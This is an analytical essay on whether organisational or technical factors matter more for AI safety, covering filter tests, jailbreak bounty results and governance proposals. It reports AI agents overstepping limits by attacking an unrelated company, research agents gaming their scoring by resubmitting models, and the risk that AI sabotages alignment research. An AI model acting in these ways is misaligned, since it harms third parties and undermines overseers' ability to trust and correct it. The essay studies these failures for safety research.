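Some critics think even the panel focuses too much on the models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that OpenAI's system did what the company had built it to do. They say the company gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it, and enforced few rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They want companies held liable for such conduct and fear that talk of uncontrollable agents shifts the blame to software.

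They are right that an agent can't be to blame in the way a company can, and their account fits the impossible tasks and the faulty rewards well. But deciding who is liable doesn't show what would have prevented the harm. A company that expected to pay for every break-in would still need to know whether to spend on isolation, staff or training, and Anthropic's comparison of models suggests that training makes a large difference. The panel's brief also covered the company's part, listing failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

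Tucker and her co-authors also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its motives. They say it shows only what text was plausible, given the training data and the situation. This is a serious problem for parts of the METR report, which relies heavily on such text, but less so for Anthropic's experiments, which measured whether the model's actions changed when the evidence did. Anthropic now partly agrees, since it regrets making strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

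Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attackers, which companies already know how to defend against. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its argument explains why ordinary precautions would have helped, but not why the agents attacked a company unrelated to their task.

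### Who wrote the record

Nearly everything known about what people at OpenAI did comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood researchers had records from more than a thousand agents, but OpenAI's investigation and its plans to fix the problems were outside their remit. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they looked almost entirely at the last week. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The independent evidence is therefore much better on the models' behaviour than on the company's, so the technical explanation looks better documented than the organisational one.

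METR says that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

A company's interests could bias its account of an incident in either direction. Blaming very capable agents and unknown flaws makes managers look unlucky rather than careless, and may even advertise the model, while blaming a configuration error reassures customers that the model is safe. Anthropic's first account was reassuring in this way, and the company deserves some credit for publishing evidence against that account less than two months later.

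After the attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the four Claude incidents is closer to such an investigation than its six days at OpenAI were, because the agreement runs for at least eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

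A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board. That agency could fault Uber's managers for the Tempe crash because it investigated how they supervised their drivers as well as how the car's software worked. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable investigation of the events of 27 June. Investigators would have to ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue, who they thought could stop it, and whether anyone was waiting for the results.

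## How much do organisational factors matter compared with technical measures?

No known study measures organisational and technical factors on one scale, so nobody can yet say how much more one matters than the other. Most research measures only one of them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) scores how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using public documents rather than records of harm. Tests of safety filters count the dangerous requests the filters stop, but don't measure whether a company would pay for a filter or turn it on.

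The closest thing to a direct comparison of organisational and technical measures is a survey of expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering requests and answers would work, compared with 59% to 79% for governance structures such as board risk committees and 70% to 91% for sharing reports of safety incidents. Filtering was the only technical measure among the top eight.

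However, wide agreement that a measure helps doesn't show how much it helps. A measure that 90% of experts think helps a little may do less than one that half of them think helps a lot. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it, which excludes most of the ways organisations fail. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry.

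### What a fair comparison would need

A proper study would vary organisational factors and technical measures separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. Researchers would first give several companies the same model and the same safeguards to choose from, then see how each company's budget, rules and lines of authority affected the result. They would also change the safeguards within a single company. In both cases, they would send the same dangerous requests and count how many got a useful answer.

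The first half of this study may be feasible, because many companies already sell access to the same downloadable models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes how these hosts differ in price, safety software and other settings, and concludes that customers need to know more about the service than the model's name. Researchers studying safety could also ask each host who chose its filter and who can switch it off. But hosts choose their own arrangements, and careful hosts might differ from careless ones in many other ways. Assigning the arrangements at random would solve that problem, but few companies would agree to it.

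Most published comparisons vary the model and the company together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The proprietary models may do better because the companies behind them take more care, or because those companies have better training methods. One older OpenAI model had a rate of 93.3%, so coming from a large company doesn't guarantee a low rate.

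Small samples are another problem. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest average scores. But with only ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the others after correction for multiple comparisons.

### The measured effect of a filter

The effects of some technical measures are much better documented than those of organisational factors. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two such filters. The researchers wrote rules about what a model may and may not help with, used AI to generate examples of both, and trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model writes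 it. The second classifier can stop the answer partway.

The researchers tested a version of the classifiers aimed at chemical weapons, using attempts to get round the model's safeguards that weren't in the classifiers' training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Adding the classifiers also meant that an extra 0.38% of real users' requests were refused, and it increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

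An earlier, stricter version was harder to defeat. Anthropic invited 405 participants to try, offering prizes of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. One participant appeared to succeed, but only because a mistake in the surrounding software let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

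Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the filter needs by splitting it into two stages. The first reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, so checking every exchange takes almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers this second check, the first stage can be oversensitive without annoying users.

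They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, with the old design as 100 | Real users' requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Two stages, reusing the model's calculations | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

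A serious weakness here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The fall in added computation is the most convincing result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1%, down from 23.7%. (The 5% that Dario Amodei gave in January 2026 probably describes older filters.) The improvement in refusals is less impressive than the 87% drop Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third.

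The evidence that the final design is harder to defeat is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate they would have found about four, but there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is better evidence of progress, though the prizes and test questions changed between some of the tests, and the company was measuring its own product.

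A filter can change how safe a product looks. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect score of 1.00, but only because filters blocked the harmful requests before they reached the models. Models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A filter that blocked everything would also stop every harmful request, so these perfect scores mean little without a count of the harmless requests the filters block.

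### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

A filter leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged, and changing it takes more training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could work out how to do that training for ten failures, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

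For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and wrote a description of its proposed training method before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

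The score was the percentage of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that training closed. The researchers combined the scores from each test with a geometric mean, so closing 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 20%. If any test doesn't improve, the overall score is zero, which stops an agent from doing well by fixing only the easiest test.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But they were far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

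Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, at $4 an hour each and not counting the chips for training, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher at $150 an hour.

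In an early trial on a leading model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

For failures that researchers can measure, a lack of methods may therefore soon be less of a problem than companies' failure to use them. This is tentative because the study didn't check whether the improvements last through long training on other tasks. The agents also needed supervision, since a monitor caught them cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance.

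### Accuracy and coverage

A safeguard's total effect depends on how well it works and how much of the model's use it covers. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks, but a company applies it to only 60% of use, perhaps because some customers have exemptions. It then stops 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of all dangerous requests. Changing each number separately gives these illustrative results:

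| Requests the filter stops where it runs | Share of use it covers | Requests stopped overall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 57% |
| 99% | 60% | 59.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |

If the company already has the good filter, making it more accurate adds 2.4 percentage points, while extending its coverage adds 28.5. If it has only the poor filter, the same extension adds three points, while switching to the good filter without extending coverage adds 51. Better management therefore matters more when a company rarely uses a good filter, and better engineering matters more when the filter itself is poor.

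The calculation assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly across all use, that each does the same harm, and that people give up once the filter blocks them. It also leaves out the cost of each improvement.

People who want to do harm may try again elsewhere when the filter blocks them. If half of those blocked try where it doesn't run, and succeed, the good filter stops 28.5% of people at 60% coverage and about 43% at 90%. At full coverage they have nowhere else to try, so it stops 95%, more than twice as many as at 90% coverage. One company can't reach full coverage alone if a rival's model gives the same help.

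Calling coverage organisational and accuracy technical is also a simplification, because a developer's managers can't extend a filter to models people have downloaded, and some subjects are harder to filter than others.

There is some evidence that weak protection against misuse of today's models often has more to do with companies' choices than with a lack of technical methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get round the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for the second. Some very recent systems still gave way to basic, widely known methods. The institute thinks such differences usually come from how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to protect best. Model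 capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack.

This is probably the best direct support for the strong claim that organisation now explains more of the difference in safety than technique does. But UK AISI published no measure of each company's effort to compare with its results. Some of the effort also went into building better techniques, so the comparison doesn't hold technique fixed. UK AISI's experts also eventually defeated every system they tested, so even the most diligent companies shared a weakness that none of them knew how to remove.

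### How each affects the other

Better technique can lead a company to adopt a safeguard it would otherwise reject, even if its managers become no more cautious. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on answering requests and will accept at most $50 million in extra costs for a filter. The 2025 filter would cost $237 million, so the company wouldn't use it. The newer one would cost about $10 million, so the company would use it for every customer.

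Organisational decisions also lead to new techniques. Sharma and colleagues say they did their work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that policy led Anthropic to fund the first filter, it also contributed to the cheaper one. Anthropic might have built the filter without the policy, since a company that sells a model wants to avoid helping someone make a weapon.

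As with the 2026 agent incidents, it is hard to say how much was due to organisation and how much to technique.

Cheaper safeguards may reduce risk less than their test results suggest, because a company that trusts its filter may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Sharma and colleagues say they wanted to make it possible to widely release models with advanced scientific abilities. Society may gain a lot from those models, but their extra danger offsets some of the safety the filter adds.

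### Systems that nobody can check

These measurements all require someone who can recognise a bad result. The objection from alignment still applies to systems whose work nobody can check, because a company can't fund or apply a safeguard that doesn't exist.

The success of automated researchers only partly answers this question. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents need a test to improve against, so the agents can't work on a failure nobody has noticed. They also worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes.

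*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes three ways handing alignment research to AI could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. It might find no solution, in which case people would know they had failed. Or it might produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect, leaving everyone wrongly confident that the next system is safe.

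Governance can help most when people know they haven't solved a problem, because they can then delay or withhold the next system. It helps much less with undetected errors, because nobody sees a reason to stop. A company could catch some of these errors by making delay automatic. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build and check a system. A company could go further and promise not to train a new system until it has finished checking the last one. That would slow the company down even if every test looked fine, but it would catch an error only if more time made the error easier to find. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses 25 expert interviews to study how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. If that happens, a proper check could take longer and longer.

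Delay can still be valuable if governments and companies use the time to prepare. UK AISI calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". A software company could use three months to fix flaws that a new model would help criminals exploit, but that time would do little to address a system beyond human control unless researchers found a way to control it.

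The buffer may also be short. According to figures the institute cited in 2025, open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. If that gap still holds, a company that withholds a leading model can expect a similar one to be publicly downloadable within a year, and its closest rivals may release theirs much sooner. If the danger is a disaster that would affect everyone, one company's restraint may protect people for only a few months.
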